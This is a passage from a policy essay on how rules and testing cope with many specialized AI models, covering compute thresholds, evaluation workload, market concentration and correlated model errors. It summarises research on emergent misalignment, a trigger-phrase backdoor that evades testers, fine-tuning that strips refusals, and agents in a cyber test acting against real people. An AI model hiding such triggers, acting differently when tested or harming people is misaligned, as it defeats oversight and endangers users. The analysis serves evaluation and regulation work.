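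Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 will be trained with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The one-third threshold for such a model would be about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate for all of Grok 4's training. Light adaptation uses far less compute. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 10.9 billion tokens, the amount Chen and colleagues used for materials science, would take about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold for that model. DeepSeek would keep its duties for the original model, and the company that adapted it would have no duties as a model provider.

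A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute has to use a different threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, about 1/130 of the threshold for the frontier model above. A modifier that crosses either threshold takes on the systemic-risk duties. For other models, a new provider only has to document its own changes.

The Commission justifies the rule by arguing that the original provider can't foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. This suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones, which is doubtful, because a little fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could in principle act on a small but dangerous change. However,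 it assures developers in its FAQ that most fine-tuning won't make them providers.

It can also be unclear who modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through OpenAI's servers, OpenAI still controls the weights, and the Commission thinks this control may matter in deciding who made the change.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defines this as a model trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. All such developers must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue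 have further duties, including assessing catastrophic risk.

Each of the 100 specialists is far below 10^26 operations, and so is the general model with the same total compute. Splitting a model into specialists helps a developer avoid this law only if the original would have exceeded that limit. The compute for a model of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP could train about 4,300 of these specialists. If each needed its own trillion tokens, together they would use more text than Epoch AI estimates is on the entire web, so data scarcity would prevent developers from avoiding the law this way. A model trained on one field's data might fall outside the law at any size, because its data would not be broad.

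New York's RAISE Act now covers the same models. Its original test combined 10^26 operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that reserve the stricter duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

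Both states hold the original developer of a frontier model responsible. The definition is unclear about whether a company that only fine-tunes someone else's frontier model has "trained" one. Even if it has, a company with less than $500 million in revenue would avoid the stricter duties.

### The federal access framework

The federal government decides which models to cover based on what they can do. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, June 2026) called for classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order sets no minimum for compute or revenue, and it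 rules out mandatory licensing.

A small model specialized in cybersecurity could therefore qualify, but the other 99 specialists would not, however capable they were. A model expert at designing biological viruses, for example, would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

Nobody outside the process can check how officials apply this. The White House finalized the framework in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

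The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If officials can apply such pressure to any model, a developer can't count on escaping review by specializing. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that a senior NSA official has said the agency wants access to "all" AI models.

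Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. A company that downloads one and trains it for cyberattacks would probably face no review under the framework unless it volunteered for one.

| Rules | One of the 100 specialists (3 × 10^23 FLOP) | One general model with the same total compute (3 × 10^25 FLOP) | Another company's light adaptation of a frontier model |
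|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Basic duties, or none if truly narrow | Basic and systemic-risk duties | Original provider keeps its duties; adapter has none as a model provider |
| California and New York | No duties | No duties | Original developer has duties; adapter's position is unclear |
| US access framework | Voluntary review if cyber capabilities are high enough | Same | Same, but no restrictions on open models after release |

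### Rules based on use and hazard

Even if a specialized model falls outside the rules for frontier models, products built on it are still subject to the AI Act's separate rules for AI systems, the products that people use. These rules depend on the product's purpose. Screening job applicants, for example, is a high-risk use whether the product runs on a large general model or a small specialized one. The European Commission's view is that the rules for both systems and models apply to AI agents, so a developer can't avoid them by combining several models in one agent.

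Medical device law also depends on what the maker intends a product to do. A model sold for diagnosing patients can fall under it at any size. Specialization may make such rules easier to apply, because a narrow product's purpose is usually more obvious than a general chatbot's. But the rules do little about a customer misusing a protein-design model sold as a research tool.

An earlier US rule, the 2023 executive order on AI, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if their training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the order's general threshold. Evo 2's training used about 22 times that amount. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Order 14409 doesn't restore the biological threshold, since its tests cover only cyber capabilities.

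### Other ways to choose which models to cover

Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold, but the EU would have to cut it from 10^25 to below 3 × 10^23 FLOP to cover the specialized models in the example. The systemic-risk duties would then apply to many ordinary language models. A low threshold for one kind of data, like the one in the 2023 order, affects fewer developers. It would still cover harmless biology models and miss a general model that learned the same biology from a small part of its training data.

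A capability test would cover a small but dangerous specialist model, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the rules apply, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training begins. Secret tests add to the uncertainty. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the federal framework favors large companies, which have read it, over open-source developers, most of whom have not. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simple compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether to expect a review. If the public screen used only compute, it would again miss small specialists.

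Rules based on use avoid burdening harmless products, but they work poorly when legitimate and harmful uses look alike, as with GPT-5.4-Cyber. A regulator would have to judge the customers as well as the stated purpose.

Another option is to regulate the developer and add up the compute of all its models. The 100 specialists would then count as 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a developer would gain nothing by dividing a general model into parts. To stop developers from spreading models across subsidiaries, lawmakers could borrow the definition of "affiliate" in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which includes companies under common control. But this approach would also cover a large company's harmless models and miss a dangerous one from a small laboratory. Even a very low limit on a developer's total could miss such a model, because adapting an existing model takes so little compute.

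## Testing many models instead of a few

Someone has to test whichever models the law covers. Developers and outside evaluators now concentrate on a handful of general models, each of which already takes a great deal of work to test. A market of specialized models could multiply that work. The increase would depend largely on whether the results for one model still hold for models made from it.

### What testing one model takes

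Most large developers have published a safety framework that sets out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, at least ten cover cyberattacks, and six cover AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind's framework covers these three areas plus harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

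OpenAI tracks three areas, but each involves many separate tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of whether the model could help a novice create a known biological threat. Six more, two of which OpenAI was retiring, tested whether it could help an expert create a new one. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's specialists supervised the model while it attacked a web browser. The model took 29 hours to break into a build that turned out to lack some protections, then 12 more to break into the official release. Outside firms tested its hacking skills and its biological safeguards, and four private organizations looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals.

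One part of OpenAI's search for jailbreaks took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the model under test. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is $400,000, which a large developer can easily afford. Expert time is harder to buy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise in which five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Experts also disagree. Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a score of zero.

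Testers may also need more than one version of a model. A model that refuses a dangerous question can look less capable than it is, so Anthropic ran many of its biology tests on an earlier version without the usual safeguards.

### How much outside evaluators can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the best-equipped government evaluator, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its director, Beaumont (2025), reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 models. That is about 15 a year, although the institute also does research and funds other people's.

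Even so, AISI ran short of time on GPT-6 Astra. It completed four tests of how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning, but none in which the model carried out tasks with tools. AISI's testing capacity can also drop suddenly. In August 2026, it reported that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had acted against real people, which their task did not call for. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October.

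AISI also depends on developers' goodwill because it has no legal power to make companies share models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the two companies would not let AISI test their new models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and based most of its assessment on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

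### How the number of tests grows

A simple formula gives the scale of the problem:

tests per year = models × releases per year × risk areas

A "test" here means a full assessment of one release in one risk area. A general model with four releases a year, each tested in five risk areas, needs 20 tests a year. Twenty specialized models on the same schedule would have 80 releases a year, more than five times as many models as AISI has been testing. Testing each release in all five areas would take 400 tests.

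The figure of four releases a year is a guess. Anthropic published system cards for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 within nine weeks in the summer of 2026, though these belong to different product lines. A specialized model might change less often. But an adapted model changes as often as its base model if its developer keeps rebuilding it on the latest version, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind.

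The number of risk areas matters more. A weather model like GenCast can't write malware or persuade anyone, so nobody needs to test it for either. If each of the 20 models had dangerous abilities in only one area, the total would fall to 80 tests, and many real specialized models would have no dangerous abilities to test.

Testers can't skip areas this way with an adapted language model, because it usually keeps most of its base model's abilities, as Chen and colleagues' materials science model did. Twenty adapted models would therefore still need all 400 tests.

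Truly narrow models pose a different problem because suitable tests may not exist for them. Most biological tests for language models consist of questions about laboratory work, which a model that outputs DNA can't answer. The company G42 acknowledges in its safety framework that less research has been done on assessing the risks of biological design tools. A regulator might need fewer tests for such models but have to pay to develop them.

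### Whether a base model's results carry over

Testers can't assess the base model once and trust the result for all 20 versions, because fine-tuning often changes a model's behavior outside the chosen field. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples was enough to make it comply with most harmful requests (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). Training on ordinary, harmless instructions also weakened its refusals, but less.

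A stranger effect is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, for instance by arguing that AI should rule over people. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

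The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the code alone doesn't explain it. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. It misbehaved widely when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

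Other kinds of harmful data have similar effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. A firm adapting a model for financial advisers could accidentally cause the same problem by choosing its training data badly.

Studies disagree about how often it happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports it in models of different families and sizes and with several training methods. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and suggests that it doesn't reliably appear below a certain size. The Llama result shows that a 70-billion-parameter model can be badly affected, so any size threshold probably also depends on the data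 and training settings. Either way, models adapted from the largest general ones deserve the most suspicion.

Researchers understand the cause better than they did in 2025, but they still disagree about why the effect spreads so widely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to a pattern in the model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced broad misalignment. This suggests that bad training data leads the model to adopt a character it had already learned from its pretraining text.

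In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. If this holds for commercial models, testers could examine a base model to help decide which questions to ask the models adapted from it.

Simple changes to training can also reduce misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, and stopping early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance. Where a developer can't stop partway, a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step) removed 76.5% of the misalignment. Zhang and colleagues, however, tried several training schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned overall and had learned the narrow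 task equally well. A firm may therefore have to give up a little performance for safety, and it has less reason to do so if nobody checks.

Remedies for misalignment can also hide it from testers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which models given some of these remedies passed standard tests but still misbehaved in particular contexts.

This evidence is a reason to check whether a base model's results still hold after adaptation, but it doesn't show that every adapted model needs a full assessment. The researchers chose data that would cause trouble, and most firms would train on good medical or legal work. The effect is also easy to detect when it is strong. If a fraction q of answers is misaligned, a tester needs about 3/q answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That is about 14 answers at 20% and about 3,000 at 0.1%. If the behavior depends on an unknown phrase,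 no number of ordinary questions will reveal it.

### What narrow models make easier

A narrow purpose can make each test simpler and more informative. Nobody can list everything a general model should do, but a model that only predicts whether a protein shell will package DNA can be checked against laboratory measurements. OpenAI uses this same task to test for dangerous skill in biological design. It set a threshold of 0.600 for the correlation between predictions and measurements, and Astra scored 0.528. By contrast, when Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, it called the result inconclusive. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with higher risk, but the test used simulated people and had become too easy.

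Many fields also already have regulators with the right expertise. Medical regulators understand the consequences of a missed tumor, and banking supervisors those of a bad loan model, while a general AI institute has to hire or borrow such people. A narrow model's failures also usually stay within its field. Software that misreads scans can kill patients, but it won't break into the hospital's network. The exception is a field where one failure can be catastrophic, such as virus design.

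The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows that a regulator can oversee many narrow systems. It authorized 223 AI-enabled medical devices in 2023, up from six in 2015, and by mid-2025 its public list had more than 1,200. Most analyze medical images, for example to flag a possible stroke on a brain scan. The 2023 total is nearly three times the 80 releases a year in the example above.

The FDA manages this by requiring manufacturers to test their own devices, then reviewing their evidence. Manufacturers have to cooperate because the FDA can keep a device off the market. It also sorts devices by risk. Well over 90% of the AI devices went through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the FDA aims to finish its review in 90 days. Final guidance issued in 2024 also lets manufacturers describe in advance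 the updates they plan to make and how they will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, those updates need no new application.

Authorizing devices quickly has drawbacks. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 60 of 950 authorized devices had been recalled, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. A bigger limit on the comparison is that, as the FDA noted in 2024, it had not authorized any device that used a large language model. Its record is therefore good evidence for how to oversee truly narrow models, but of little use for adapted ones, whose abilities extend well beyond their stated purpose.

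### Sharing the burden

Frontier developers already save work by comparing a new model with one they have assessed. OpenAI didn't run its most advanced biology tests on GPT-6 Luna, a less capable model, because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise starts from the finding that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. For models that don't advance the frontier, Anthropic may leave out its most expensive studies, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

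This shortcut works better for abilities than for behavior. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the model did not advance the company's frontier but posed a higher alignment risk than earlier Sonnet models, though still a very low one. The shortcut also doesn't work for a specialized model in its own field, where its developer has tried to make it better than its base model.

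Testers can instead concentrate on what has changed. When OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra, it reused Astra's test results and studied the new risks of long, unsupervised work. In one test, an agent received 500 emails in each of 100 simulated runs. About a third were written to trick it into actions such as leaking data or redirecting payments. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. But dots use Astra's parameters unchanged. A model adapted by fine-tuning needs broader testing because its parameters have been altered.

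Suppose testers assess a shared base model in full, which takes 20 tests a year, and then give each release of the 20 adapted models a short check in all five areas. If c is the cost of a check as a share of a full test, and p is the share of checks that turn up something and lead to a full test, then

tests per year = 20 + 400 × (c + p)

| Arrangement for 20 specialized models | Full tests per year, or the equivalent |
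|---|---|
| Full tests of every release in every area | 400 |
| Truly narrow models, one risk area each | 80 |
| Shared base, checks at a tenth of the cost, no problems found | 60 |
| Same, but one check in ten leads to a full test | 100 |
| Same, but half of the checks do | 260 |

Nobody knows p for ordinary commercial adaptations. If the early-stopping results hold up, careful developers could keep p low. The saving also depends on the 20 models sharing a base. If they came from five different bases, the first term would rise from 20 to 100, unless the developers of those bases had already tested them and published the results.

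Automation can lower c. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) announced the open release of Hawk, a platform for running very large numbers of evaluations in the cloud. A small company or a medical regulator could use either. But the tests themselves stop being useful over time. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four biology tests for novice-level threats because models may have become too good at them. Anthropic plans to drop an automated test of DNA design because it doubts that high scores mean the designs would work. Someone has to keep writing new tests for each field, so the work grows with the number of fields even if running the tests costs almost nothing.

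Another approach is to assess the developer instead of each model release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they use and monitor AI. METR considers periodic assessments of this kind much more promising for judging the risk of misalignment than tests of one model at launch. A developer with 20 specialized models would need one such assessment, though a longer one.

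METR's pilot was voluntary, and any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing. It looked at how developers use AI internally, so it would not reveal what a customer's version of a model does. An assessment of four large companies also can't cover the many small firms that download an open model and adapt it themselves, and testers would have to find those firms' models before they could test them.

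## Who would hold the capability

Specialized models would be easier to find and test if a few large companies made them all. But data scarcity seems to favor a larger number of makers, because hospitals, drug companies and manufacturers own data that AI developers lack. A specialized model also needs a base model, chips to run on and a way to reach users. Different companies may control each of these, so a few companies could control one of them even if control of the others is widely spread.

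### Base models and compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* reports that Google alone held about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022.

The companies that train the leading models do not always own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud providers, including Google, which competes with both. OpenAI still probably used the most compute of any frontier developer in December 2025, equivalent to 1.74 million H100 chips, compared with 1.58 million for Google DeepMind. Most AI compute goes to users other than the top developers, but Epoch AI thinks those developers may take a much larger share within a few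 years. Small firms could then find it harder to rent chips.

Companies that adapt open models depend on very few base models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. In February 2026, 69% of new adaptations started from Alibaba's Qwen models and 11% from Meta's Llama. That month may have been unusual, since Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5, but Qwen's share had been at least 40% since May 2025.

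The leading model family can change quickly. Qwen had only 1% of new adaptations in January 2024, and Llama peaked at 44% that August. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the use of open models of all kinds became much less concentrated from early 2024, as thousands of people made their own versions. A growing number of developers can still all start from the same few base models.

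### Field-specific data

Ownership of specialized data is much more dispersed, and many owners are willing to sell access. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, collected the terms of publicly reported deals, including these:

| Owner | Buyer | Data | Reported terms | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | News archives | More than $250 million over five years | Yes |
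| Reddit | Google | Users' posts | About $60 million a year | No |
| Wiley | Anthropic, Amazon and Perplexity | Scientific publications | $23 million | No |
| Shutterstock | Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple | Images and video | $25–30 million per deal | No |
| Tempus | Drug and AI companies | Anonymized patient and genetic data | $200 million over three years | No |

Most licenses are non-exclusive, so the owner can sell the same data again. Brokers make this easier. The Information describes Protege, a startup that gathers data from organizations such as medical labs and soccer leagues and sells AI companies access to it. Another startup, OOAK, sells historical business records for training models on office work. OOAK says its annualized revenue has passed $100 million (Business Quarter, *OOAK commercialises corporate data for AI*, 2026).

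These sums are small next to what large developers spend on computing. Quartz (2026) cites an estimate that the market for AI training datasets will be worth $4.44 billion in 2026, about a ninth of Anthropic's annualized spending on compute and infrastructure. The estimate evidently leaves out acquisitions. In 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data.

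### Access to users

Three companies reach most users of general chatbots. The analytics firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's market share at 46.4% in June 2026, Gemini's at 27.7% and Claude's at 10.3%, with no other company above 5%, according to Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026). These shares match the services' reported user numbers, so they seem to count someone who uses two chatbots as two users. The market is more concentrated when measured by activity. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives ChatGPT more than 81% of the sessions on six chatbots in September.

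Consumer figures are a poor guide to professional markets. OpenEvidence became popular with American doctors without a general chatbot to bring it users, and a company that sells software to banks or factories could sell a specialized model to its existing customers. Reaching users is therefore less of an obstacle for specialized models than for a new general model.

### Why capability might spread

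The computing needed to adapt a model costs very little. The further pretraining that Chen and colleagues gave their materials science model would take roughly 140 hours on one H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, which would cost less than $300 at $2 an hour. Preparing the data, paying staff and running failed experiments would cost far more, but a hospital or a mid-sized manufacturer could afford the total.

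The open models available for adaptation are also fairly close to the best closed ones. They have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The true gap may be larger, because developers can tune their models to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones.

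Some data owners would rather build their own models than sell. In late 2024, OpenAI offered $500 million for Medal, a site where people share videos of themselves playing games, The Information reports. The deal fell through, and Medal started its own AI lab, General Intuition, to train models on the videos. Disrupts' *GuideAI and vRad renew data deal to extend AI vascular diagnostics* describes an exclusive license that gives GuideAI, a specialized developer, medical images from 2,100 American hospitals. While the license lasts, a larger company can't simply buy the same collection.

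Drug companies have found ways to combine their data without handing it over. Goodwin's *Proprietary Data and Specialist AI* (2026) describes TuneLab, which Eli Lilly set up to share models trained on its own research data, which it values at more than $1 billion. Biotech companies can use the models for free. In return, each one trains them further on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model, so no partner sees another's data. Small developers also license their models to large drug companies. Noetik has licensed its cancer models to GSK, and Chai Discovery has licensed its drug-design models to Pfizer.

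### Why it might stay concentrated

Data scarcity makes private data more valuable, but this doesn't necessarily help its owners become AI developers. If a hundred owners sell non-exclusive licenses, a large developer can train one model on all hundred datasets, while each owner still has only its own. Scarcity spreads capability across more organizations only when owners refuse to sell or sell exclusively to specialists.

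Owners who let a developer train on their data can't easily withdraw it because, as Goodwin warns, deleting the original files doesn't remove what a model has learned from them. Payment can also tie the owner to the developer. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that News Corp receives part of its payment as credit for using OpenAI's models, and that switching providers becomes more expensive as a company builds those models into its own systems.

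Large developers are looking for data in many fields. In December 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing licenses for specialized data on topics such as genomics, and that OpenAI had spoken to the diagnostics company Revvity and the accounting software firm Xero. Even a company whose business is collecting unusual data may work with a frontier developer. According to Fortune (2026), Basecamp Research, which gathers genetic data from nature, is building a collection of a trillion genes with Anthropic.

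Developers can also produce the data themselves, much as Reed expects when he suggests they might take over one industry after another. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. A drug company needs far more than one laboratory, but this one gives Anthropic a source of biological results that no data owner can withhold.

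Makers of specialized models also depend on other companies continuing to release open models. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen's weights, existing specialized models would keep working, but their makers would need another base model to keep up. Qwen's rapid rise suggests they could switch if someone else still released a competitive model.

On balance, current evidence suggests that many organizations would build specialized models but depend on a few companies for base models and chips. Hospitals and manufacturers can gain real power over AI in their own fields, especially if they keep their data to themselves, but they are much less likely to become independent of those suppliers.

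### Building with permission

Rules about who may use a model can also concentrate capability. Hundreds of laboratories could develop drugs with a restricted model like GPT-Rosalind, but one company could admit or remove any of them. The company would have more power over them if its model were much better than the alternatives.

A developer that enters its customers' industry has a conflict of interest. If it runs its own drug program, for example, it might be tempted to keep its best biology model from rival drug companies and give safety as the reason. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because a commercial refusal can look the same as one made for safety.

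Open models limit how long the advantage lasts. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that they trail closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity, somewhat more than they trail in general ability. The best open model on its cybersecurity index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, could already turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Restricting a model may therefore give defenders about half a year to prepare before anyone can download something similar. The developer will probably have a stronger restricted model by then, and its customers would still need its permission to use that one.

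### Finding, bargaining with and checking developers

A government can identify a handful of large developers and negotiate with each. METR needed the agreement of only four companies for its pilot assessment, and the US Commerce Department could get Anthropic's two most advanced models withdrawn with a single intervention. But large developers are hard to check, because they hold most of the information about their models and outside testers often rely on their cooperation. A government that depends on a company's models may also hesitate to punish it.

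With many small developers, no single company has that much influence, but a regulator has to find the developers before it can oversee them. Lambert and Brand identified adaptations through a label on Hugging Face that names the base model. That method misses models that companies adapt on their own servers and never upload. Monitoring cloud providers would not help much either, since a 140-hour job on one chip looks like an ordinary commercial job. Even if a regulator found every developer, a hospital, a bank and a two-person startup would differ greatly in their ability to meet the same safety standard.

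Regulators could instead put pressure on the makers of base models. For open models, those makers are increasingly Chinese companies, whose models were the basis for 70% of new adaptations in February 2026. American or British officials have much less influence over Alibaba than over OpenAI.

Restricted access makes users identifiable, because the developer has to know who its customers are. The developer could give a regulator its customer list and records of misuse. The weakness is that the developer also sets the conditions for access and judges whether customers meet them. An outside body could audit those decisions and hear appeals from organizations the developer has turned away.

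### When specialists share a flaw

Twenty specialized models adapted from the same base are less independent than they look, because they begin with the same parameters. Light training may leave many of the base's weaknesses in place. Distillation can pass them on too. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that exploitable flaws in a large model can spread unnoticed to every smaller model trained on its outputs. An attack developed against one product might then work on many others.

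Researchers measure this dependence by the correlation between models' errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail together. When n models have the same correlation with one another, they are worth only this many independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested four families of models on forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters and ten different models to about 2.2. Adding more models hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent forecasters cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.5 for copies and 2.5 for different models. Ten copies trading in a simulated prediction market were right 67.6% of the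 time, no better than the 70.2% of a single copy working alone.

This experiment didn't test specialists adapted from one base, but they would probably fall between copies and unrelated models. If they do, a hospital that checks one Qwen-based product against another gets much less protection than it expects. Using products with different bases would help, but only moderately.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Part of this comes from the method, which subtracts the outcome (1 or 0) from the probability each model gave. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends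 on the baseline for independence and on which models and questions researchers include.

Shared errors can do harm even when each model is accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates a labor market in which firms screen résumés with the same model or with different ones. If every employer uses specialists built on one base model, an applicant the base model misjudges may be rejected everywhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that a shared scoring method can seem best to each firm yet leave society worse off than independent judgments would. It also cites evidence that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people, so buyers could often get more variety without losing accuracy.

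One safety advantage of a shared base is that a tester who finds a flaw in it can warn companies that have built models on it. Repairing those models is harder, because a corrected version from the base's developer doesn't change the copies that other companies have already downloaded and adapted. Each company has to repeat its adaptation on the new version or fix its own model, and nobody has a complete list of the companies to warn.

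## Risks that appear only when models are combined

Models built on the same base tend to share weaknesses. Models that differ may each supply an ability that the others lack, so a group of them may have a dangerous ability together even if tests show that each model lacks it alone. Tests confined to one field can therefore miss a cross-domain risk, which is a harm that requires abilities from several fields.

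A harmless example from the debate on reinforcement learning as a service involves a plumbing robot and an electrician robot, neither of which can work out why a tap gives people electric shocks. Suppose the plumbing robot knows which pipes lead to the tap, and the electrician robot can find a damaged cable but doesn't know that a pipe touches it. An inspector who tested each robot alone would correctly report that neither can trace the shock. But if a third program passed findings between them, the two might trace it within minutes. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the same problem in networks of AI agents as a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

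### How many combinations there are

A set of n models contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. Twenty models form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and more than a million groups of all sizes. Updates add to the work because each release changes 19 pairs and 171 triples, and each model has four releases a year in the earlier testing example.

| Group | Number of groups | New versions per year | Tests per year in five risk areas |
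|---|---|---|---|
| Single models | 20 | 80 | 400 |
| Pairs | 190 | 1,520 | 7,600 |
| Triples | 1,140 | 13,680 | 68,400 |

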